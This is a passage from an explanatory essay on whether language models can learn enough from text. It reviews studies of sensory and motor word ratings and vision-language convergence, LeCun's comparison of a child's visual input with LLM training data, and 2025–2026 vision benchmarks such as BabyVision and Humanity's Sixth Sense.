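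Later studies have extended the colour results to other models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, seemed to come closest to the fine detail of human colour judgments. So images may well add something to the rough layout of colours that a model gets from text.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Researchers also test how much can be learned from text by comparing a language model with a vision model, which learned from images. They show photographs to the vision model and give captions of the same photographs to the language model. They then check whether photographs that the vision model represents as similar have captions that the language model also represents as similar.

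In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. They conjectured that both are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that the things people perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

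The finding has held up, with qualifications. Some researchers doubted that the trend continued in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that it does if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model still agree far less than two models of the same kind. They also warn that the size and shape of the networks can distort the similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained networks scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Without a baseline, a high score may only show that two networks have the same design.

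*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence, from experiments that changed a model's output. For each word, the method finds the direction in a model's internal vectors that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision models and language models approximately matched after a single rotation. When the experimenters took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of part of an image, the vision-language model reported a different object there.

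This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a text-only model's representation of "dog" has nothing in common with a vision model's. But it doesn't show that reading is as good as seeing. The need for informative captions suggests that the agreement depends on how much of the scene the writer described.

### Where word ratings come apart

The best-known evidence that text leaves something out comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The study used 4,442 English words, among them "flower" and "justice", that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measure qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how positive, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste,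 smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much they experience it through actions of the hand and arm, foot and leg, mouth and throat, torso, or head.

Four models from 2023 rated the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on both text and images. The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions as the human raters. Asking how much the models themselves experienced a word kept producing replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead.

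People don't agree perfectly about such things either, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as another person would.

| Type of scale | Comparisons (scales × models) | Model about as close as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 was the only model to succeed on any of the sensory and motor scales. It succeeded on six of them and on all seven of the other scales. The preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations above 0.90 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on how positive a word is, but only 0.38 and 0.58, respectively, on foot and leg actions.

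The published paper suggests two reasons why movement had the worst results. The first is that people may describe their movements less often than what they see. Few writers mention how an ankle moves on the stairs, for example. The second is that concepts of movement may depend more on having moved. Either reason seems plausible.

The main weakness of this result for forecasting is that the task, rating how much people experience flowers with their torsos, has no practical use. Poor physical common sense might cause poor ratings, but the experiment didn't test that.

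### Have newer models closed the gap?

Larger models have generally come closer to people on ratings of this kind. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly follow human patterns, apart from some inflated scores, while GPT-3.5 does not.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It covered 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest in early 2026. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. The 0.76 is an average over scales such as morality and time as well as colour and touch, so it doesn't show how far the sensory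 gap has closed. The paper breaks down results by type of scale only for two small models from Google's Gemma family, which were well behind people on the sensory scales.

In another experiment, models listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words, as people had done in an earlier study. For "art", someone might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four types, including bodily experience, emotion and word association, and compared the types that models and people gave for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the correlation between groups of people was about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They mentioned bodily experience about as often as people, but for different words, and larger models were no better.

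When prompted, models can often describe how a concept relates to the senses, but they don't include this unprompted where people would. Chlapanis and colleagues think that more text and larger models probably won't fix this. They may be right, but this test has the same weakness for forecasting as the ratings.

Evidence also suggests that part of the gap in ratings comes from models failing to express knowledge they already have. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal model. At first, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.08). After further training on human ratings of 2,358 English words, the model rated other words, and its correlations with human ratings rose above 0.8 on seven of eleven sensory and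 motor scales. The lowest correlation was 0.56, for taste.

This training used only words and numbers. It might have taught the model new facts about the senses, or just how to use the scale. Some of the results suggest that the knowledge was already there. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the model's ratings of English words, including ratings of their links to movement. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead, its ratings barely improved, so at least some of what it learned was how to do one task.

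### What images added

Xu and colleagues also looked at whether learning from images explained GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. They expected images to help most on scales related to sight, and the results matched. How closely a scale is tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement. In the preprint, GPT-4 is at 0.76 on the visual scale and GPT-3.5 is at 0.27. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because people can often handle what they can see.

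This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, most of them undisclosed. For Google's pair of models, the same analysis accounted for only 26% of the variation, and Gemini, which had learned from images, did not match human ratings as closely as another person did on any of the six sensory scales. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4. As far as is publicly known, DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, which makes images look less necessary. Marjieh and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with its predecessors and found that it improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste. They attributed the improvement to better training on text.

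A cleaner comparison uses pairs of models that share a base. Developers often make a vision-language model by adding a vision component to an existing text-only model and training the combination on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared several such pairs within a larger group of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation, and gave them to the models as text only. Examples include whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether the elbows of someone standing with their hands behind their back are higher or lower than their hips.

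| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

Guessing would score 25%. Learning from images added 2.3 percentage points on average, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. The large Qwen2 scored about 13 points higher than the small one, and both are text-only. On a second task, which tested whether a model places a word such as "small" closer to "little" than to "big", vision-language models again showed no consistent advantage.

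Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 69%, against 86% for people. On questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92% and people scored 88%, but on visual questions it scored 60% and people scored 85%. Oddly, the models did well on smell and taste, though they had never smelled or tasted anything, and did worst on vision, the one sense for which many of them had received training data.

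Most of the visual questions that models struggled with were about shapes and positions, often after something had moved or changed. One question was which way the opening of the bottom part faces after someone cuts the numeral 3 in half horizontally. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose up. Yang and colleagues blame the training data. Vision-language models mostly learn from still images paired with text, and captions usually describe what is in a picture, not what would happen if someone folded or turned the object.

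If that explanation is right, training on captioned photographs mainly teaches a model to connect what it sees with words it already had, which is quite different from what people get from their senses. Yang and colleagues suggest adding video, touch sensors and practice in real or simulated environments, but they didn't test whether any of these would help.

The study has weaknesses that matter for a forecast. The human baseline came from seven graduate students, who scored only 66% on one group of colour questions, so some of the official answers may be debatable. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers had usually added vision to a finished text model instead of training on text and images together from the start. The results are weaker evidence about models trained that way.

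It is also unclear whether the errors come from poor perception or poor reasoning. A model could have learned exactly what a 3 looks like and still lose track of the pieces when it has to work out how one would be cut. Further training on similar questions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 58% to 79%, though it still did much worse than people on the spatial ones, and similar training didn't significantly help the Qwen2 models. Better reasoning could fix much of the problem without new senses if the errors come mostly from reasoning. But if models need to watch and handle things to learn how they move, developers will have to collect data that is much scarcer than text.

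## Does a child take in more data than a language model?

Captions rarely describe what happens when someone folds, turns or drops an object, but a small child sees this all day. In his best-known argument, LeCun estimates how much a child has seen and compares it with the text used to train an LLM.

LeCun repeated the calculation in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) at the end of November. He said a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that nearly all the text on the public internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion. At three bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. (A byte is enough to store one letter, and a terabyte is a trillion bytes.) A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes.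 LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that AI will never reach human level by training on text alone.

### How the child lost its lead

In earlier versions of this comparison, the child took in far more data than the language model. LeCun gave one version in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, and another in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

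| Version | Sight | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 (Business Today) | 2 years at 20 MB a second: 600 TB | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes: 20 TB | 30 |
| March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast) | 4 years at 20 MB a second: 1,000 TB | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes: 20 TB | 50 |
| November 2026 (IT之家) | 4 years at 2 MB a second: about 100 TB | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes: about 100 TB | About 1 |

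Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of the visual data rate. LeCun used to assume that two million nerve fibres each carried ten bytes a second, and the newer figure amounts to one byte a second each. His estimate of the text also grew, by a factor of three to four and a half, because he now counts more tokens and more bytes per token. He had dropped the large ratio by the end of 2024, when he told an audience at Johns Hopkins that the two amounts were about the same, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

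The lower rate fits the physiology better. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an estimate based on recordings from guinea pigs, whose retina sends about 875,000 bits a second. Scaled to the roughly one million output cells of a human retina, this gives about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. Oddly, Xie and Alanwar also repeat the old claim that a four-year-old has seen fifty times as much data as the text in the largest training sets.

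### From "as much" to "never"

If a child takes in fifty times as much data as an LLM, the shortage of data could explain what the LLM lacks. But if both take in about the same number of bytes and the LLM still can't do what the child does, the difference must come from what the data are about, how well each learns, or what each started with. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas the numbers in a neural network usually start out random.

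LeCun blames both the data LLMs get and the way they learn. In a New York debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which 林 covers in *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, he said that a four-year-old can learn from this much data to pour water and clear the table, while an LLM can't even wash the dishes. He also complained that LLMs learn inefficiently, since a person would need half a million years to read their training text.

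The comparison of skills is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds, because the child and the model are each good at what their data were about. The child has spent four years watching and handling cups, while the model was trained on text about contracts and computer programs, and no four-year-old can write a program that would be difficult for an LLM.

Brown replied that slow learning need not stop a machine from overtaking people, and gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. This seems right, but a Go program can play itself any number of times, and the rules determine who won. Public text is limited, and LeCun thinks the largest models have already used nearly all of it. Brown's analogy therefore works best where a machine can generate problems and check its own answers. LeCun and Manyika (2026) mention two such cases, computer programs and mathematical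 proofs, in their published conversation *Learning Abstractions*. The analogy works less well for physical tasks such as washing dishes.

Blind children are a harder case for any argument based on how much data sight provides. A child born blind receives none of the 115 terabytes. Xie and Alanwar list estimates from the 1980s that put touch at about a million bits a second, and hearing and smell at about 100,000 each. Over 16,000 hours, those add up to about 9 terabytes, at most about a seventh of what an LLM reads. The estimates are old, and nobody has a modern one for touch as a whole. Still, people born blind have general intelligence, so it can apparently develop on fewer bytes than an LLM has already had. LeCun could answer that touch and movement teach things that text doesn't, but then his argument would no longer depend on the amount of data.

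### Bytes and lessons

If someone looks at a cup on a table for a minute, their optic nerves deliver 120 megabytes, nearly all of which repeats what arrived in the first second. Video is similarly redundant because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

LeCun argues that redundancy is an advantage because self-supervised learning needs it, as Le (2025) recorded in *Model Distillation*. In this kind of learning, a model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels. It can't learn anything from pure noise, because no part helps predict any other. In a video of a rolling ball, each frame helps a lot in predicting the next, and a model that learns to make these predictions has learned something about how balls move.

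This is a fair defence of learning from video, but it undermines using bytes to measure how much there is to learn. The more predictable the next frame is, the less it adds. Compression gives a rough idea of how much of the data is predictable. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which a language model, trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of photographs to 43% of their size and recorded speech to 16%. Video should compress much further, since its frames also repeat one another. Text can be compressed too, so neither of LeCun's totals measures how much a learner could get out of the data.

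The podcast host Lex Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun in 2024. He suggested that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may carry far more than a byte of video. A photograph of a car, for example, takes a few hundred thousand bytes, while the word "car" takes three. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate description of what people perceive and imagine. He said people don't use words when they picture a water bottle turned 90 degrees or plan how to build something out of wood. He also said that the reality an AI learns from "doesn't need to be physical" and could be a simulation.

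Both men seem to be right, but about different kinds of facts. A sentence can state in a few dozen bytes that a bridge closes at nine on weekdays, which might take weeks of video to establish. But a few seconds of video show how syrup folds as it lands on a plate, which hardly anyone has described in enough detail to predict the next fold. Whether text can be enough depends on which of these kinds of facts general intelligence needs, and we can't determine that by counting bytes.

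### Ten bits a second

The count also varies enormously with where in the nervous system it is taken. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* explains that the researchers Zheng and Meister got their highest figure, over a billion bits a second, by multiplying the six million colour-sensing cells of one eye by about 270 bits a second each. *The restless brain* gives figures that fall along the path from the eye to awareness. The lowest figure is Landauer's estimate, cited in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011), that people learn things they can later recall at about two bits a second. Multiplying each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours gives the following totals.

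| What one counts | Bits a second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light falling on the retina | 10 billion | 72,000 TB |
| Output of the colour-sensing cells in one eye | 1.6 billion | 11,500 TB |
| Signals leaving one retina (guinea-pig estimate, scaled up) | 10 million | 72 TB |
| Signals leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7.2 TB |
| Signals reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.07 TB |
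| Conscious awareness | 100 or less | 720 MB or less |
| Behaviour | 10 | 72 MB |
| Lasting memory | 2 | 14 MB |

The ten bits per second for behaviour come from Zheng and Meister, who found that people handled information at roughly that rate in every activity they surveyed, including typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the number measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. In typing, choosing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't.

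The 72 megabytes measure a child's output and decisions, while the 115 terabytes in LeCun's calculation measure sensory input. The smaller figure therefore can't replace the larger one in a comparison with the 60 terabytes an LLM reads. Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second is also disputed. Xie and Alanwar report an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. If they are right, the ten bits per second leave out much of the skill that LeCun says machines lack.

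If only language is counted, an LLM takes in far more data than a person. By age 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. Frank (2023) estimates that LLMs take in three to five orders of magnitude more, or 1,000 to 100,000 times as much. His possible explanations include that children's other senses connect words to things and that children hear much of their language in conversations they take part in. This gap may be better evidence for LeCun than his own calculation, because children learn to talk from far less language than an LLM reads, and their senses may well be part of the reason. But a learner with vastly more text may not need the same help.

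### Sixty-one hours of Sam

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Vong and colleagues trained a model on a child's view of the world to find out what it can teach. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of six and 25 months. The model received the video with a transcript of what people were saying, and learned to match images to words. Scientific American reported that this was enough for it to learn the meanings of certain nouns. Some cognitive scientists had thought that children need built-in expectations to learn words so quickly, but the model was fairly basic and had none of these built in.

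Sixty-one hours is less than half a percent of LeCun's 16,000. At 2 megabytes a second, that is about 0.4 terabytes, so some word meanings can be learned from a small fraction of what a child sees. This supports the idea that sight helps to ground language and that a machine can use it in the same way. It also makes the 115 terabytes seem less important, at least for nouns.

But the task was narrow. A model that can match a picture of a ball to the word "ball" is still far from being able to predict where the ball will roll. The model also couldn't choose where to look or what to pick up, as Sam did while wearing the camera. LeCun describes babies of about eight months in high chairs who drop one toy after another to watch them fall. A recording would show a model the falling toys, but the model would not have chosen to drop them.

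### Three frames of a falling apple

A child may be a poor standard for how much data a mind needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that even the best human minds fail to use most of the evidence they have. His story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, and telescopes record every change in what turns out to be a message. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a huge team of physicists and cryptographers studying such a transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

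Yudkowsky went further. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would treat the theory as a hypothesis worth considering, though perhaps not the leading one.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied by working out what the frames could reveal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and some markings vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. From these changes, a clever observer could infer that the apple is a three-dimensional solid. A third frame makes it possible to detect acceleration. A few more make it very likely that the acceleration is constant, and further frames add almost nothing.

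They can't show why the apple falls. Under Newton's law, any two masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them going straight down, with no visible pull between them. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of under three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, that would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a mistake in dividing by the mass, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder.

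Other explanations fit the video at least as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull equally on everything. To prefer Newton's explanation, the observer would have to suppose that there is an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind before he could measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory. Relativity would be even harder to infer, since the early evidence for it came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and in starlight passing the Sun.

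titotal admits that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would think of the equations, as a mathematician might. On that reading, the reply mostly misses him. They also differ little about Galileo's law, which titotal thinks a handful of frames would suggest. The disagreement is over how far reasoning can go beyond what the observations can distinguish, and there titotal seems to have the better of it.

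This counts against LeCun's argument in two ways. If Yudkowsky is even partly right, a better learner could get by on much less than a child's 115 terabytes. And if titotal is right, some things can't be learned from any amount of ordinary seeing. A four-year-old has watched thousands of objects fall without learning that objects attract one another. She will learn it later, in words, because someone with the right equipment wrote down what he found. But titotal's point also limits what a model can learn from text, since it can only read about observations that somebody made and recorded.

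### Plenty of video, and no date

The calculation is still useful for comparing the supply of text and video. A large part of humanity wrote LeCun's 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and there is no other body of text that size to add. One child's eyes take in as many bytes in four years, and a hundred cameras, each recording 2 megabytes a second day and night, would record that much in a week. Much of the footage would be worthless, for the reasons titotal gives, but some of it would show things that people rarely put into words. Video therefore looks like a large source of data that AI has so far used poorly.

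The main difficulty has been learning from video. LeCun worked on predicting video for at least ten years before text prediction took off, because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He told Manyika that video turned out to be much harder than text. According to his account in The Decoder, attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for some twenty years. His world models are meant to avoid this problem.

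The calculation gives no estimate of how long it will take to find a good way to learn from video. The figure would be 115 terabytes whether somebody found one next year or in 2050. LeCun has not treated it as evidence of a long wait. In the Johns Hopkins talk where he called the two amounts about equal, he also said AGI was several years away, but not decades.

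## How well do current models see and hear?

The leading models of 2026 accept photographs and screenshots, unlike the text-only chatbots of 2022, and many also accept sound and video. Whether they still lack perception depends on how much of the information in a picture or recording they can use.

### From a photograph to tokens

A language model represents its tokens as vectors, which are lists of numbers. To let it process photographs, developers add a second neural network called a vision encoder.

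The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, or patches. It uses numbers learned in training to turn the red, green and blue values of each patch's pixels into one vector. Further layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can come to reflect that the fur is on a dog's ear. The system then typically merges neighbouring patches and converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those for words. The language model reads them in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question and writes its answer as it would for text alone. Many models handle sound similarly, by cutting a recording into short slices.

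Suppose each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, each of which has to summarise 3,072 colour values. Doubling the photograph's width and height before dividing it into tokens would spread small details over more of them, but the model would have four times as many tokens to process. Developers therefore limit the number of tokens, and the lower the limit, the more detail each token has to represent.

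The vision encoder can be a very small part of the system. According to Parasail (2026), a company that hosts Kimi K3, the model has 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers, of which 401 million, or about one in seven thousand, belong to its vision encoder. Kimi K3 was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The ratio understates how much of the system is used for vision, because the language model also does a lot of processing on the visual tokens.

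### Where the detail goes

*ResVision* (2026) traces how detail disappears inside one current model, Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next. One experiment used pairs of finely striped patterns that were the same except that the light and dark stripes were swapped. The vectors from the encoder's first step still differed clearly between the two patterns, but the finished visual tokens were almost identical, so no amount of later reasoning can tell the patterns apart.

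Models can also fail to use detail that the encoder has preserved. In another experiment, the model had to count between 6 and 20 objects in a row that was ten tokens wide. It was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten objects, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more than ten. But a simple classifier trained on the same visual tokens gave the right number every time. The classifier had an easier task, since it was trained on similar rows and only had to choose among seven numbers, but the tokens must still have contained the count.

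Many systems now let a model crop a picture and enlarge the part it needs. This gives a small detail more tokens, but the model receives the crop as a separate picture and can lose track of where it came from. When the model had to place an enlarged detail in the complete scene, it succeeded 72% of the time with both the crop and the whole picture, but only 40% to 58% of the time with the crop alone.

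*ResVision* combines zooming with choosing a suitable scale for each picture and resending the whole picture with every crop. Across 29 tests, this raised the average score of four current models from about 72% to 76% without retraining. The gain is modest, but it came entirely from pictures the models already had, so their apparently poor eyesight is at least partly poor use of the image.

### Ten points for sight and ten for hearing

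*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence that also underlies many IQ tests, and scores each out of 10. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0 for vision, 0 for hearing and 27 out of 100 overall. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 4 for vision, 6 for hearing and 57 overall.

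| Ability | Part | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Recognising and describing images and clips | 4 | 2 |
| Vision | Generating images and short videos | 3 | 2 |
| Vision | Visual reasoning, such as rotating a shape mentally | 2 | 0 |
| Vision | Scanning, such as finding the way through a maze | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speaking naturally | 3 | 2 |
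| Hearing | Telling speech sounds apart | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing | Rhythm | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing | Judging music | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from vision and hearing. It still lacked 43 points, 10 of them in vision and hearing. But four of the ten points it earned in these areas are for drawing and speaking, which are outputs. On the parts that involve perception, it scored 6 out of 14.

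Perception also affects other abilities. GPT-5 lost six points for working memory, all on tasks with pictures, sounds or both. It lost two for induction (working out a rule from examples), and Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute that loss mainly to visual puzzles. It also lost seven for speed, and several of the speed tests involve images or sound. Counting all of these would bring the total that depends on perception to 25 of the 43 missing points, which is an upper limit because some of the speed tests can be done with text.

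So a GPT-5 with perfect sight and hearing would have scored at most 82. It would still have scored zero for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They also warn against relying on the total, because a model can score high overall and still have one crippling weakness. They accept that other weightings would be reasonable.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave touch and motor skill out of their definition, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. Someone who thinks perception requires a body would say that this omits the main thing GPT-5 lacks. The scores are also getting old, as the definition's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

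### Bad eyes or bad reasoning?

In October 2025, Khoja (a co-author of the definition) and Hiscott collected results from more specific tests. Two of the results compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, from May 2024.

| Test | Skill | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (part of the test) | Spatial reasoning | 43.8% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| MindCube | Remembering where things are while moving through a space | 38.8% | 59.7% | Higher than GPT-5 |

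On SPACE, the gap between model and human scores shrank from 45 points to 18 in fifteen months. The GPT-5 figure comes from internal testing at the Center for AI Safety, which led work on the definition.

Models did much worse on IntPhys 2, a test from Meta in which they judge whether the events in a video are physically plausible. The best models in 2025 scored only slightly above chance. This is close to LeCun's complaint, since a model that can't tell an impossible video from an ordinary one hasn't learned much about how objects behave, even if it can name everything on the screen.

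A model can fail such tests because it sees or reasons badly. Matrix puzzles, in which the solver has to find the missing shape that completes a patterned grid, help separate the two causes. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of the puzzle than when given the image, and with the description they beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the weakness is in perception.

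That seems mostly right, but describing the image also solves part of the puzzle. Whoever writes "a black triangle inside a circle" has already decided that colour, shape and position matter and that line thickness doesn't, so some of the improvement may come from the model having less to work out.

Khoja and Hiscott make the same argument about ARC-AGI, a series of tests built from grids of coloured squares. In the original puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. An engineer found that models did much worse when he enlarged the grids without changing the logic, though people would hardly notice the difference. But an ARC grid can also be written as text, with a digit for each square's colour. A 10 by 10 grid then takes 100 digits, and the same grid at double size takes 400. A model reading the digits could do worse because the text is longer,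 rather than because of poor vision.

Models have since nearly solved the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the company's newest flagship model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions. The Foundation confirmed that score using a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI designed, but measured 62.7% with the standard setup it uses to compare models.

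Solving ARC-AGI is impressive as reasoning, but it is weak evidence that models now see well. A string of digits captures the test's coloured grids completely, while nobody can write out a kitchen that way. For the same reason, models' earlier failures on the test were weak evidence that they saw badly.

### Tests that children can pass

Another problem with many older vision tests is that a model can answer questions without looking at the pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on a set of college-level picture questions with the pictures removed. The paper's own test uses tasks that need almost no knowledge or language, such as following a tangled line or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults answered all 388 questions. In January 2026, the results were as follows.

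| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blocks in a 3D stack, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Following lines to see what they connect | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Mazes | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Whole test | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed best. The models did comparatively well when a pattern followed a rule that can be put into words, and badly when the answer depended on an exact contour or on tracing a line through several crossings.

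Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored well below the three-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro beat them but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. The comparison with children has become a memorable way to describe how badly AI sees, even though a 20-point gap on this test is only four questions and all the children came from one school.

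Chen and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they turn shapes into words too early. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the route of a line in sentences ("It curves down"), confused two lines where they crossed and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. A person can follow the line by eye without describing it. This explanation fits the counting experiment, where the number was in the visual tokens but the language model couldn't extract it. However, the evidence for the explanation is largely what the models wrote about their reasoning, which may not be how they reached the answer.

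By July the scores were far higher. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's model page on Hugging Face, lists BabyVision scores of 85.7% for Kimi K3 and between 81.2% and 90.5% for four competing models. The highest is less than four points below the adults' score.

These models could write and run Python programs, which people taking the test could not. A program can enlarge a corner of the picture or follow a line pixel by pixel, so these scores measure a model with tools, unlike the January figures. On ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be impossible for the models of early 2025, Kimi K3 solved 23% without Python and 41% with it, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts was right. Moonshot also had a good opportunity to prepare for BabyVision, since some of the people who created the test work there. But the competing models scored about as well, so preparation at Moonshot can't fully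 explain the scores.

Whether a model's use of tools should count depends on the purpose. If the aim is to get visual work done, a model that writes a program to trace a line has traced it, at least when there is time to run the program. But this doesn't show that the model sees as a child does.

### Would the car fit?

Models do worse on a newer, harder test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 photo and video questions that most adults can answer at a glance. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked cars. Another is why somebody in a video stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and most models scored below 40%.

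The pictures matter, because GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed them. The human score of 93.1% is high partly because the researchers kept a question only if all the reviewers agreed on its answer. They dropped nearly 3,000 of the 3,466 original questions. The human score is therefore a poor estimate of how often people read scenes correctly in ordinary life, but this filtering doesn't explain why models get so many clear cases wrong.

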